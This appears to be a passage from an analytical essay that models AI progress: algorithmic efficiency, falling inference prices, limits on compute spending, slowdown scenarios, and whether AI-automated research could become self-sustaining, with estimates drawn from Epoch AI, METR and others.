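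Some methods help large models more than small ones, so their average benefit across all sizes depends on which models are in the sample.

Researchers also usually measure algorithmic progress much as economists measure TFP, by taking the growth in capability and subtracting what extra compute would explain. The remainder therefore includes the effect of better training data and any error in the compute figures, and those figures have become scarce for models released since 2024.

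*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that the time horizon rises roughly with compute to the power of 0.454. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which at that exponent requires 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14 times as much effective compute. Growth in training compute supplies a factor of about four, leaving a factor of 3.5 (95% interval 1.9 to 37) for better algorithms.

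Since 2024 the horizon has grown about 17-fold a year. By the same formula, effective compute must have grown more than 500-fold a year, but training compute grew only fivefold. Either algorithms became about 100 times more efficient each year, or reasoning models get more from each unit of effective compute than the formula implies. Either way, most of the speed-up came from new methods rather than cheaper chips.

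### The price of a fixed level of performance

Users see these gains as lower prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run AI models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025. The benchmarks test graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering. For each one they fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂ × year

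where s is the model's score, so β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, halving every four to five months. Hardware improved by around 30% a year, which accounts for only a ninth to a sixth of that decline. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because any company can host them. After dividing out the improvement in hardware, they attribute the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. Competition probably explains much of why prices fell faster across all models.

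Price declines varied widely around the average. On the science benchmark, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The software data are so sparse that they are consistent with no decline.

The cost of running the benchmarks nevertheless stayed level or rose, because newer models are larger and use more reasoning tokens. Falling token prices can therefore mislead, since a reasoning model may cost less per token but more per answer.

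### What limits spending

Spending on AI cannot outgrow the economy for long. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If it grew 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have, it would reach $43 trillion in three years, more than the annual output of the United States.

Individual companies have more room to increase their spending on compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate constraint. But AI companies pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so their budgets depend on investors'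 expectations as well as revenue.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year and reach 100% after about two years.

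AI developers could still enlarge their training runs by moving compute from other work. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work. But developers also need chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold.

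Power and construction add delays. The largest data centres draw close to a gigawatt and take about two years to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite press reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Lengthening training runs will also soon stop helping. A developer who wants the best model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better chips and methods. If chips and methods improve at a combined rate g, the effective compute from a run of length L is proportional to L·e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, g is ln(4.05), or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Training compute would then grow 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold,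 unless developers added chips faster. If hardware stopped improving, developers would gain less by waiting and the best length would rise to 10.9 months, a small one-time offset to the lost hardware progress.

### A slowdown worked through

If spending growth halves on a logarithmic scale, from 3.5-fold to 1.87-fold a year, the effect on capability depends on whether algorithmic progress requires compute. Algorithms might keep improving threefold a year, because the ideas come from researchers. Or their improvement might slow in proportion to compute growth, because researchers need compute to test their ideas in experiments.

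In the table, the percentages compare the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute with its present value.

| Scenario | Training compute, yearly growth | Effective compute, algorithms independent | Effective compute, algorithms tied to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends | 5.2-fold | 15.6-fold (100%) | 15.6-fold (100%) |
| Performance per dollar stops improving | 3.5-fold | 10.5-fold (86%) | 8.1-fold (76%) |
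| Spending growth halves | 2.8-fold | 8.4-fold (77%) | 5.5-fold (62%) |
| Both | 1.9-fold | 5.6-fold (63%) | 2.8-fold (38%) |

A complete halt in hardware progress would slow AI capability growth less than halving the growth of spending would. If the time horizon follows a power of effective compute, its doubling time lengthens as these percentages fall. With spending growth halved, a horizon that now doubles every four months would double every 5.2 months if algorithmic progress is independent of compute, and every 6.4 months if it depends on compute.

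Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, assume in their main model that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so halving the growth of all compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When they add human researchers as an input, the same slowdown in compute reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, reported in the press in 2025, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. AI systems would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The 80% horizon would reach one month seven years later than on that trend. The delays would be longer if extra compute also brings diminishing returns, for which they found weak evidence.

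The model's main weakness is that it assumes the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025. The horizon has since grown much faster without a comparable jump in the growth of training compute, so something other than compute can change the pace. The model's dates are therefore probably too late, though the argument that less compute means slower progress still holds if experiments matter. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues forecast a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the horizon's growth "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms partly making up for it.

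### When AI does the research

Kurzweil's feedback loop depended on computers getting cheaper. In the modern version of his argument, the loop can continue without cheaper computers, because better software gets more research out of the same chips.

In the equation from the first section, dA/dt = k·R·A^φ, A now stands for algorithmic efficiency. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. With an exponent λ on R, usually below 1, to allow for duplicated work, the yearly gain is proportional to A^(λ+φ). Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ + φ > 1, and without duplication any φ above zero is enough. Economists write the same condition as

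r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

Here r is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Small differences in r have large consequences, as this example shows for λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months:

| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Time until the formula gives infinity |
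|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 6 months | 21 months | Never |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 2.1 months | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Falling research productivity does not rule out an explosion. In semiconductors, φ is about 0.8, which gives an r of about 5, even though research productivity halved every ten years. Chip progress did not explode because people, rather than the chips themselves, did the research.

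The best software data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record the gain from each change and the number of tests they run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r for Stockfish at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r could be slightly above 1. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, the median estimates exceed 1, but not by a statistically significant margin, and each is based on a single average growth rate. For the American economy, r is only 0.25 to 0.32.

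Forethought concludes that r for AI software is probably above 1, because efficiency has grown faster than the number of researchers. It estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months. If research effort grew two- to threefold a year, as staff numbers at frontier AI companies have, r would be between 1.3 and 2. But Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 5 to 14 months for language models, which gives an r between 0.5 and 2.4. We therefore cannot tell from existing data whether r is above or below the threshold of 1.

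### Experiments need compute

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many tests they can run. If research effort combines labour L and experimental compute E as L^α·E^(1−α), with E fixed, better software multiplies only the labour, and the condition for hyperbolic growth becomes α·r > 1. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for r, but with that α, r would have to exceed 1.5.

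The requirement could be even stricter, because in this formula enough labour can always make up for missing experiments, which may be false. Research on how well labour can replace experiments has so far been inconclusive.

Forethought replies that efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If doubling efficiency halves the compute per experiment, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold returns to 1. Training each new generation of models takes months, but better algorithms could shorten those runs.

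This reply works only if small experiments reveal what happens in large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which they do not:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which progress stops until developers get more compute. The evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scale points in this direction. Developers may, however, have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build large models, and might look for different ones if compute stopped growing.

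AI may also speed up only part of the work and leave the rest as a bottleneck, as cheap computing did in the wider economy. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares current AI agents to a robot that picks only the low apples. That would produce a spurt of growth that could look like the start of an explosion.

### The evidence in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in terms a company could measure. In Epoch AI's data, capability rises by 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.72. They assume the same relationship holds for algorithmic efficiency, so one more point requires about 15% more efficiency. They also set r to 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The feedback therefore sustains itself if one extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more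 productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% a point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, equivalent to 2–4% a point.

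The result is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But tenfold growth fits badly with the rest of the calibration, because combined with fivefold growth in compute it would have raised the ECI by about 25 points a year, rather than the actual 14.

A separate calculation also suggests that the feedback is too weak. The response of research to better AI should equal γ·S, where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems and γ reflects how far a better model can replace a larger number of weaker ones. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies, so a response of 15% would require S to be at least half. According to a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending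 on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend around $150,000 in a working year, which is probably well below half the combined cost of the researcher and the experiments.

However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of research compute spent on running its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the gain per ECI point keeps increasing, an average over the past 16 points understates the current feedback. In their commentary for METR, two of the economists say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

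Some people at the laboratories expect more. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers moved from asking chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that write whole files. In an August 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. Clark's prediction could come true without that tripling, because full automation need not accelerate growth if r is below 1.

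Tests of AI on research tasks give less support to the explosion argument. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster to train. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions with budgets of up to $10,000 each. METR roughly estimates that spending the same amount on human work would have yielded a speed-up of about 4%. Further progress was hard because the volunteers had already found the easy gains, but frontier laboratories are in a similar position.

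The best evidence for self-sustaining growth is METR's later finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The finding does not establish such growth, because Anthropic's compute spending was also growing fourfold a year. The faster progress may also be limited to coding and other work that computers can check. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the two leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, failed to meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on real tasks.

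### What a hardware trend can forecast

A trend in performance per dollar can forecast the cost of a given computation, as long as the trend holds. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $136 million in five years. If it grows 32% a year, as it has over the longer record, the same run would cost $250 million, less than twice as much.

Forecasting AI capability also requires assumptions about budgets and algorithms. Over the same five years, effective compute would grow about 900,000-fold on present trends, but only about 180-fold if hardware stopped improving, spending growth halved and algorithmic progress depended on compute. Neither figure includes feedback from AI research. Kurzweil dates human-level AI by the price of enough computation to match a brain, and his method therefore leaves out most of the factors that determine the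 date.
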